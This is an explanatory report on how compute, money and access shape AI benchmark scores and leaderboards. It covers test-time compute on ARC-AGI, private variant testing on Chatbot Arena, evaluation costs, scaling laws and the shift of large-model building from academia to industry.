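The best-known example of a score rising with test-time compute dates from December 2024. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, describes testing a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on 100 semi-private puzzles at two levels of compute.

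| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens in total | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Cost in total | $2,680 | $456,000 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Using about 172 times as much compute raised the score by 11.8 points, or roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase. Only the cheaper run stayed within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and it still took first place.

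The dollar figures are approximate because OpenAI never sold this preview version. ARC Prize has changed its estimate twice, and the figures in the table use the price of o3-pro, a later product. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reported a much higher estimate in 2025. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The Decoder reported that the o3 model released in April 2025 scored only 41% at low compute and 53% at medium compute.

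Models that anyone can pay to use now score higher than the $456,000 run. ARC Prize's *Results* lists models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in November 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, scored 87.5% in August 2026, matching the $456,000 run from 20 months earlier. Smaller models are further behind on the newer versions of the benchmark. Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a system must learn by playing, GPT-6.2 scored 100% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the better small models, scored 5.8%. The advantage of heavy spending on ARC-AGI-1 therefore lasted less than two years, but by then the competition had moved to harder tests.

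On ARC-AGI-3, too, a higher score does not always cost more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the highest. The cost of the whole run fell from about $38,000 to $26,000, probably because a model that reasons more at each step needs fewer steps to win a game. In software that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and compacts long records, the score was between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort, for $17,000 to $23,000. Changing the software helped far more than raising the effort, and cost less. By contrast, The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Opus 5 can cost more and perform worse at higher effort settings.

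OpenAI reported that the same kind of change, turning on retained reasoning and compaction, raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. These settings were available to all customers, but OpenAI knew better than ARC Prize how to use them. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepted that different companies would use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

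### Developers' own paired scores on coding tests

Some developers publish scores for the same model with and without extra attempts. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over ten runs with one attempt per task. It also reported a "high compute" score of 82.0%, for which the model made several attempts at each task in parallel. Anthropic threw out any solution that broke the software tests visible to the model, then used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest.

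The 4.8-point gain is larger than chance would explain. Based on the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on this benchmark, the best of ten ordinary runs would typically score about 2.3 points above the average. The gain is also large for this leaderboard, where more than half of the new records in 2025 were improvements of less than 0.9 points. The selector did not use the hidden tests that decide the score, so users could in principle get the same benefit. But Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot work out what the extra points cost.

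In September 2026, OpenAI published scores for two models on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. The four-attempt scores count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, so they don't measure whether the model could identify the correct one.

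If every task had been equally hard for GPT-5.6 Sol and its attempts had been independent, four attempts would have solved about 96% of the tasks. The actual figure was 27 points lower, because the model almost always fails on some tasks and more attempts don't help there. Four attempts with the older model also solved fewer tasks than a single attempt with the newer one, so on this test a group with the newer model would beat a group that made four times as many attempts with the older one.

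### Renting the compute

Training a leading model requires thousands of chips, but anyone can rent a finished model and pay by the token. Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens at its release. At those prices, one attempt at each of the 100 HLE questions in the AI Security Institute's experiment would cost at most $96 with the usual 64,000 tokens per question. With 5 million tokens per question, the cost would be between $1,500 and $7,500 if every attempt used its whole budget, which few did. Many university groups could pay that for a gain of about 12 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the limit from 16 to 30 million tokens could add $4,200 to $21,000 to the cost of 100 tasks, for a gain of 0.3 points.

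Small groups can also run these methods on their own hardware. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, used one consumer graphics card and two free models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each problem, the system made ten rounds of attempts, chose a search method for each round, and used a small scoring model to check the reasoning steps. This raised Llama 3.1 8B from 43.8% to 65.4% on MATH-500 and Qwen 2.5 7B from 71.2% to 81.4%. Even with the extra compute, Llama scored lower than Qwen did in a single pass. Results on the harder AIME'24 are less convincing, since Llama went from one correct answer to three out of 30, and the paper reports single runs.

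Renting does not give every group equal access. The high-compute o3 test cost more than the $103,000–350,000 that Strubell and colleagues estimated for developing an entire language-analysis system. Some systems, such as the o3 preview and Anthropic's internal scoring model, are not for sale. And a small group that invents a better training method has to show its value on a model it can afford to train, which renting a stronger model at test time cannot do.

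The experiments compare compute budgets for the same model, and none compares rich groups with poor ones. They give good evidence that more compute can raise scores by 5 to 12 points on some tests, which would be enough to change the order of a crowded leaderboard. On other tests, such as HealthBench, a richer group would gain almost nothing from longer attempts. Where the gains are large, a smaller group can often achieve them too, but only if the leading group reports its compute budget, its rules for resubmission and how it selects answers.

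## What leaderboards show about private variants and the price of a score

Outsiders rarely learn how many versions of a model a company tried before publishing one. But on Chatbot Arena, private versions compete in the same votes as released ones, so researchers who collect enough votes can count the private ones. The count of 27 private Meta models came from one such audit, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, cast between January 2024 and April 2025.

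Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They began asking questions in November 2024, after Cohere's open model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in fewer votes than commercial models. The researchers' counts are easier to trust than their estimates of how much the site's practices raised scores, because the organisers disputed the estimates but not the figure of 27.

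### Private testing

The site, whose name is now Arena, turns users' votes on the answers to their own prompts into a strength $R$ for each model. It does this with the Bradley-Terry formula, which also ranks players in sports and online games. The chance that model $A$ beats model $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

The leaderboard shows these strengths as points. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

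Singh and colleagues sampled votes from the live site between January and March 2025 and traced the unnamed models to their developers. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in March, the month before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on a leaderboard for questions about images. On the main leaderboard, Google had 10, Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic laboratories had none.

Meta then publicly entered a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one people could download. The organisers described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. They said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the downloadable version to the site.

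### How much the best variant gains

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests several variants and publishes the best, but their paper gives two different results. The gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation between variants would have to be about 65 points for the first result and about 27 for the second.

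They also ran a small test on the real site. They entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Then they entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

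Arena replied that the gain from private testing is small and temporary. In its own simulation, with 3,000 votes per model, the best of 50 tested models gained only about 11 points. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the Cohere simulation confuses luck with real differences between variants. The advantage from luck fades as new votes come in after release, and the note argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

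The organisers are right about the identical copies. Margins of 20 points imply a standard deviation of about 11, so two copies of one model would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The 38-point gap between the two different versions would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so one version was probably better with Arena's voters. A developer that picks the better version has not cheated, as long as it releases that version.

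But a lucky 11 points would move a model up about four places on the leaderboard until new votes removed them. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model won only 58% of votes against the model in 20th place. That is a lead of about 56 points, or 3 points per place on average.

### The new rules

The organisers changed their policy within a month of the paper. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, dated 27 May 2025, stated that every developer may test several variants before release. If a developer had tested more than 10 in parallel, the site would mark its score as "provisional" until the released model had 2,000 new votes. The organisers also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model that voters tested anonymously has, since September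 2025, been marked "preliminary" after its release until it has enough new votes, regardless of how many variants its developer tested.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by setting a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and permanently publishing every private score. Arena has adopted neither rule. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets a developer test several variants if the system has capacity, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. Willison was disappointed that the organisers' first response did not address this point. He argued that hidden scores encourage companies to game the ranking, and that publishing them would also help the public judge how well those companies build useful models.

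New votes after release solve the problem of luck in private testing. Hays and colleagues, who work at MIT and have no model on the site, agree with the organisers on this. But they point out that a company can get the same advantage in public by releasing several nearly identical models, because each gets its own votes and the company benefits from the best score. If ten companies have equally good models and one of them enters ten copies, its chance of first place rises from 10% to 53%.

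They tested this with simulated votes, using Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. With one extra copy, some models rose seven places or more. The gains were larger in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had met 30 times or fewer.

They propose that each company rank its own models before the results come in. If a model then outscored one that its company had ranked above it, Arena would lower its score to match. A lucky copy could no longer overtake the model the company had named as its best, so extra copies would bring almost no benefit. Nobody would have to decide which models are copies.

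### What compute buys and what access buys

A company needs compute to train many different variants and to run them for Arena's users. Identical copies need no further training, so gaining places that way takes little compute. Medium-sized companies could also test models privately. By Arena's count, which covers image models and a slightly longer period, Cohere tested nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This suggests that something other than a lack of compute kept academic laboratories out. Singh and colleagues think that only some developers knew they could test several variants, while the organisers say the policy had been public since March 2024.

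Access to voters' prompts is a separate advantage, and Singh and colleagues found that developers had very unequal access. They estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of votes involving its models.

| Developers | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models, combined | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models, combined | 8.9% |

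Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a fully open-source model usually comes with its training data and code as well. Arena objected that its own statistics put open models at 40.9%. The last two rows add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure, so the two sides mostly disagree about which models to call open.

The shares differed partly because the site did not show all models equally often. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of votes, while no Reka model appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena says it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. But this gives developers of high-ranking models more data, which can help them rank highly again.

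Testing more variants also brings more data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt the model receives, whereas a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. The near-removal affected 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones.

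To measure how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. They used the same number of training steps for each but varied the share of training examples that came from Arena. They then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

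| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled with no increase in compute, while accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. The model got better at the kind of prompts Arena users write without becoming more knowledgeable. Some prompts recur almost unchanged, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

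Arena replied that the experiment has no bearing on its leaderboard, because a model judged the answers and the prompts were fixed. That is too dismissive, since rankings on ArenaHard have a 98.6% correlation with Arena users' votes. But each version was trained only once, a judge model may favour a particular style, and a gain on a weak 7-billion-parameter model may not carry over to a leading one. The experiment is good evidence that the data helps with Arena-style prompts, but weaker evidence of how many places a model would gain from it.

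Cohere had enough Arena data to run this experiment itself, so the advantage is not limited to the largest companies. Companies may now be able to buy some of this access directly. The investor-research site Sacra reports that Arena sells private evaluations, in which AI companies test unreleased models on Arena's users.

### Hidden variants on other leaderboards

On most leaderboards, nobody can count the private variants. Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask, in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before its published lead stopped being convincing. The answer depends on how similar the variants are. In their examples, choosing the best of 27 related variants inflates a score about as much as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones.

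They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks downloadable models by their average score on six tests. In 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically significant, even assuming no hidden variants. The top model's lead was one of the three exceptions. It would remain convincing if the developer had tried up to 13 to 17 variants, but not if it had tried 27, unless they were very similar. On a newer version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's lead over its neighbour was convincing even after allowing for 27 variants.

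Xu and colleagues found the same crowding at the top of SWE-bench Verified. When they re-ranked the models on random sets of tasks, each of the two tied leaders came first only about 30% of the time, and the third model came first 26% of the time. They could not clearly separate the top 13 of 173 models. A small group in tenth place may therefore have a system as good as the leader's, despite its lower rank.

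Most leads between neighbouring models, then, would be unconvincing even without hidden variants, but the variants still affect which model comes first in a group with similar scores.

### The cost of running a benchmark

Volunteers judge models on Arena for free, but on most tests of AI agents, whoever wants a score has to pay for it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. Its 21,730 runs, each one attempt at one task, cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per run.

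That paid for one attempt at each task, which is not enough to show that an agent is reliable. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, one agent solved 60% of the tasks in a customer-service test on a single run but only 25% in every one of eight runs. Repeating the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes even more runs, nine per system.

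The next table gives the article's cost estimates for single benchmarks. The first three estimates vary greatly with the model and software, so the table shows the most expensive case for each. The last column multiplies the cost by eight.

| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost | Eight repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer-service tasks for an airline | up to $180 | up to $1,440 |
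| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 programming tasks | up to $1,600 | up to $12,800 |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant with tools | up to $2,829 | up to $22,600 |
| The Well | One network design on 16 scientific datasets | $2,400 | $19,200 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | $5,500 | $44,000 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to replicate | $9,500 | $76,000 |

PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference from scratch. With o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, each paper costs about $400 in model use, or $8,000 for all 20. A second model checks the work against 8,316 criteria for another $1,320, and renting GPUs adds a few hundred dollars.

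The Well tests neural networks that simulate physical systems such as fluids and supernova explosions. A group entering the benchmark has to train its network separately on each of the 16 datasets, with five learning rates each. That is 80 training runs of 12 hours each on an Nvidia H100, a powerful GPU, or 960 GPU-hours. Comparing four designs takes 3,840 GPU-hours. A group with enough compute to train its network once may therefore need 80 times as much to enter.

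A funded university group can afford many of these prices if it wants one score for its own system. Some agents, for example, cost less than $10 to run on GAIA. The expense becomes prohibitive when the group also wants to test rival systems and run everything several times. Comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each would cost about $170,000.

### Higher spending without higher scores

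Higher spending did not reliably bring higher scores on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Kapoor and Stroebl report that asking a model for more reasoning effort lowered its accuracy in most runs. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one agent cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. On GAIA, an agent that cost $2,828 scored 28.5%, and one that cost $1,686 scored 57.6%.

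These price comparisons involve different models and software, so they can't show what would happen if a group spent more on the same system. They do show that a poor choice of model or software can waste far more money than a small group has, and that a good agent can beat a more expensive one.

The result on reasoning effort is a closer test, because it compares settings of the same model. It seems to conflict with the AI Security Institute's experiment, in which larger token budgets raised scores. The scoring probably explains part of the difference, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct answer, whereas an agent that reasons for longer can abandon a good answer or run out of steps. The experiments also changed different things, since a token limit only stops a model that would otherwise continue, while a higher effort setting changes how it works from the start. Kapoor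 and Stroebl's comparisons rest on few repeats, so some of the drops may be noise, but noise alone would not lower the score in most comparisons.

A leaderboard that shows only accuracy leaves out what each score cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard plots accuracy against cost, so readers can see that an agent scoring 42% for $171 is better than one scoring 40% for $1,577. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that when cost is missing, researchers have a reason to keep using more tokens until the score rises.

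### Shorter tests

Much of the money spent on older tests was unnecessary. In 2022 researchers at Stanford spent roughly $100,000 running 30 language models through HELM, a collection of 42 sets of questions and other tasks. A later analysis found that 100 to 200 times less compute would have produced nearly the same ranking. Its method gives every model a short test first and uses more compute only on the models that do best.

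Other researchers have shortened single benchmarks. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, but tinyBenchmarks estimates a model's score from 100 of them with an error of about 2%. It uses item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability. The same approach reduced the Open LLM Leaderboard from 29,000 questions to 180. Short tests work because nearly every model gets most questions right or nearly every model gets them wrong, so those questions do little to distinguish better models from worse ones.

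The cost of testing agents is harder to reduce. One method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 without changing the ranking much. It would reduce the cost of running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times from $320,000 to between $91,000 and $160,000. Each remaining task still requires a long and expensive attempt, and its result varies from run to run. There is no general way to shorten tests that consist of training networks, such as The Well.

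A small group can use a short test to see roughly where its model stands, which is often all it needs during development, but a short test can't support a claim to first place by half a point. If a model is right 70% of the time, its score on 180 randomly chosen questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Well-chosen questions reduce this error, but Yang and Chen could not separate most neighbouring models even with all 28,659 questions. Groups that want to prove a narrow lead still have to pay to run a longer test.

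### Who can pay for independent tests

In 2026 cost began to limit who can check AI companies' claims. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that academic groups, journalists and government safety institutes now run out of money before technical ability. The evidence is strongest for academics. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, had stopped adding new models by April 2026 to work on the reliability of its results. OpenAI created a version of PaperBench that skips running the code and costs less than half as much, because many groups could not afford the full test. Government institutes vary more in what they can afford, and the UK's AI Security Institute could pay for attempts of up to 100 million tokens in its experiments.

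The price of reaching a given score falls quickly, so last year's tests become cheaper to repeat. This helps groups that study older models, but outside testers usually want to examine the newest models on the hardest tests.

Sharing results would save money too. An AI company, a university and an auditor often pay separately to run the same model on the same benchmark, then publish a single accuracy figure that nobody else can reuse. Kapoor and Stroebl released all 2.5 billion tokens of their agents' logs, and the Every Eval Ever project collects results from many groups in a common format. Anyone can use such records to study agents' mistakes or plan a smaller test, but untested models still have to be run.

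Testers of unreleased models are limited by access as well as money. In July 2026, testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they sometimes had days instead of weeks to study a model. They often shared one connection with other testers and soon reached its usage limit, so they could not run large evaluations even if they could pay for them. Companies are also free to choose who gets access. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

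## Training compute, scores and builders of released models

Somebody has to train a language model from scratch before anyone can tune it, choose the random seed that scores best or pay for longer answers. Few groups can afford to train one that ranks near the top of a leaderboard. How much they gain depends on how far extra training compute raises scores.

### From compute to prediction error

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of text. Its perplexity is the number $e$ raised to the power of its loss, or prediction error. When researchers train a series of models from one family with more and more compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. The curve is usually a power law, according to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). A simple version is

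$$L(C) = L_{\min} + k\,C^{-\gamma}$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. $L_{\min}$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers fit the constants $k$ and $\gamma$ to their results.

Suppose that $L_{\min}$ is 1.70, $\gamma$ is 0.15, and a model trained with $10^{23}$ operations has a loss of 2.02. These numbers are invented but realistic.

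| Training compute, operations | Loss above the minimum | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{23}$ | 0.32 | 2.02 | 7.5 |
| $10^{25}$ | 0.16 | 1.86 | 6.4 |
| $10^{27}$ | 0.08 | 1.78 | 5.9 |

A hundred times as much compute halves the part of the loss above the minimum, since $100^{-0.15}$ is about 0.5. The first hundredfold increase lowers perplexity by 1.1. The second takes a hundred times as much compute as the first and lowers it by 0.5.

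AI companies rarely publish their own loss curves. OpenAI did in November 2026, and a month later Kaplan (2026), who is Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss falls over time at both companies, but the curves cover only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve science problems and write code, so a scaling law for loss explains only part of a benchmark score.

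### From prediction error to benchmark scores

A benchmark score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so it does not follow a power law. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use an S-shaped curve instead:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(\theta_m - d_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $d_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

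For example, suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds 1 to the number inside the brackets, and a model starts at 27%. Successive tenfold increases would raise its score to 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. A group with a hundred times the compute of its rival would lead by 46 points if the rival scored 27%, but by only 10 if the rival scored 88%. The formula from Schwartz and colleagues, in which each tenfold increase adds a fixed number of points, is a good approximation only in the middle of the curve.

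Compute therefore gives the largest advantage on benchmarks of medium difficulty. On very hard benchmarks everyone scores close to zero, and on easy ones groups with less compute have nearly caught up.

### Scores and compute in databases of released models

Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using data collected by Epoch AI. They did not include training compute in the fit. They chose an S-shaped curve partly because earlier work had found that scores roughly follow one as compute grows.

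Comparing released models gives weaker evidence than a scaling experiment, in which a developer trains one family of models at several sizes and can keep the design and the type of data fixed. Among released models, the larger ones also tend to be newer and to come from companies with better data and more engineers, so part of the rise in the curve comes from improvements other than compute.

Developers have also stopped publishing the numbers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the parameter counts, training data sizes or training times of several of their largest recent models. For such models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from what is known about the hardware or the model's design. If it can't, it may infer the compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Estimates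 based on benchmark scores can't be used to test whether compute raises scores, because they assume that it does.

Outsiders' estimates of training compute can also be far off. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind the company's Claude models. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year used less than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If outsiders infer a large training run from a high score, they overestimate the compute used by efficient models, and the link between compute and scores looks stronger than it is.

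Databases also miss some models altogether. A company that spends heavily on a disappointing model may never release it, which makes large training runs look more reliable than they are. Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which probably excluded many models from small groups.

Some models are clear exceptions to the general trend. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and credits careful selection and cleaning of its training data. The OLMo models come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that is large by academic standards but much smaller than the companies it competes with.

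### Who builds the largest models

Besiroglu and colleagues studied 650 notable machine-learning models from several decades. They counted a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for models of its time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams from industry alone built about 81% of them in 2022. Collaborations have built about a fifth of the large models since 2012.

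The gap was widest for models that learn from unlabelled data, such as language models. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, industry built 16 on its own and universities built one. The largest such model from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, a 2020 protein model. The team had access to supercomputers at a US national laboratory but used less than 1% of the compute behind industry's largest model.

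The newest counts are even more lopsided. Epoch AI listed 95 notable models from 2025, which Stanford HAI divides as follows.

| Builder | Notable models, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 87 | 91.6% |
| Industry and academia together | 5 | 5.3% |
| Academia | 1 | 1.1% |
| Other | 2 | 2.1% |

OpenAI released 19 models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Universities appear mainly as partners. Tsinghua University took part in four models and the University of Illinois in three.

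The fall from 10% to 1% mixes two measures. Besiroglu and colleagues' figure is a share of the most compute-intensive models, while Stanford HAI's is a share of all notable models, including small ones. A like-for-like comparison would probably show an even lower academic share of the most compute-intensive models, since industry trained the largest ones in both periods.

Besiroglu and colleagues count a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, has historical importance, or ranks in the top tenth of AI publications from its period by citations. Epoch AI uses similar criteria and chooses the models for its list by hand, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. Researchers cite a company's model partly because so many people use it. A university may do important work, such as inventing a training method or showing that a benchmark is flawed, without releasing a model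 that could make the list.

These lists show who builds well-known models, which is not quite the same as who holds the top scores. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson examined leading results on benchmarks for tasks such as image recognition and translation. Industry had the leading model, alone or with a university partner, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. This is close to direct evidence that top scores have moved to richer groups. But the figures include joint work with universities, so they overstate how far academics have been excluded, and they do not show that compute was the reason.

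### Compute as the cause

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, tried to identify the cause using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They took the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest as a turning point. A neural network trained on GPUs won, and deep learning suddenly became popular. Few people had expected this, so research groups could not have prepared for it.

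They then estimated how many papers each type of institution would have published at AI conferences without deep learning. To do this, they combined conferences in fields that deep learning had hardly affected, such as software engineering, into an artificial comparison group. The next table shows how many more or fewer papers each type of institution published per AI conference per year than estimated.

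| Institution | Change in papers per conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms (Fortune Global 500) | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

Elite universities gained nearly as many papers as the largest firms, so the divide was more between strong and weak institutions than between companies and universities.

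The design is good evidence that deep learning caused the change, but deep learning needed more than compute. Ahmed and Wahed point out that large firms also had huge private datasets and could outbid universities for staff. Firms hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of the divergence to compute in particular, based on an analysis of the words in the papers. They count accepted papers, which need not include a top score, and their data end before language models became so expensive.

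Besiroglu and colleagues found a similar pattern by topic in about 1.2 million publications from the 25 largest areas of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. A 10% rise in the use of terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in an area's abstracts went with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers from academic-only teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%. These are also correlations. An area that becomes commercially valuable would attract both companies and compute, so the academic share would fall even if universities had all the chips they wanted.

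Academics have adapted by studying models that companies give away. The number of papers on BERT and related models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. This keeps universities active in research on large models, though companies decide which models academics can study.

### Better algorithms

Scores also rise because developers learn to use compute more efficiently. Ho and colleagues estimate that each year, developers need about a sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

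*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites lower estimates, one from 2024 of threefold a year for pretraining and a later one of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Ho and colleagues' figure may be higher because benchmark scores also reflect progress in reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Even at threefold a year, a method from four years ago needs about 80 times as much compute as the current one.

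This seems to favour small groups, who could make up for a small budget with a better idea, but many of the best ideas help large models most. Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) with mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. In his hypothetical example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient with $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient with $10^{25}$. A group that could run only the smaller test would see a 10% gain and might drop the idea.

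*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 came from changes that would have brought far smaller gains at the compute budgets of 2017. Two such changes made up 88% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a new balance between model size and the amount of training text. If the total gain had been a thousandfold, these two would have contributed about 440-fold and all the other innovations together about 2.3-fold. The 88% figure is uncertain because the paper extrapolated it from its own experiments. If it is roughly right, larger compute budgets produced much of what other researchers have counted as better algorithms.

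If training efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for large ones, small models would become about 3.4 times as efficient to train over three years and large ones about 16 times. These gains would widen the lead of groups that train large models.

### Falling prices

The cost of using a model has fallen even faster than the cost of training one. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less.

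Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until rivals catch up. Prices fell faster on mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than on games (7- to 10-fold).

All the estimates show the price of reaching a fixed score falling quickly, but the rate varies a lot with the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found declines of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the performance level. Another found a 24.5-fold decline on MATH-500 but only a 3.2-fold decline on AIME 2024.

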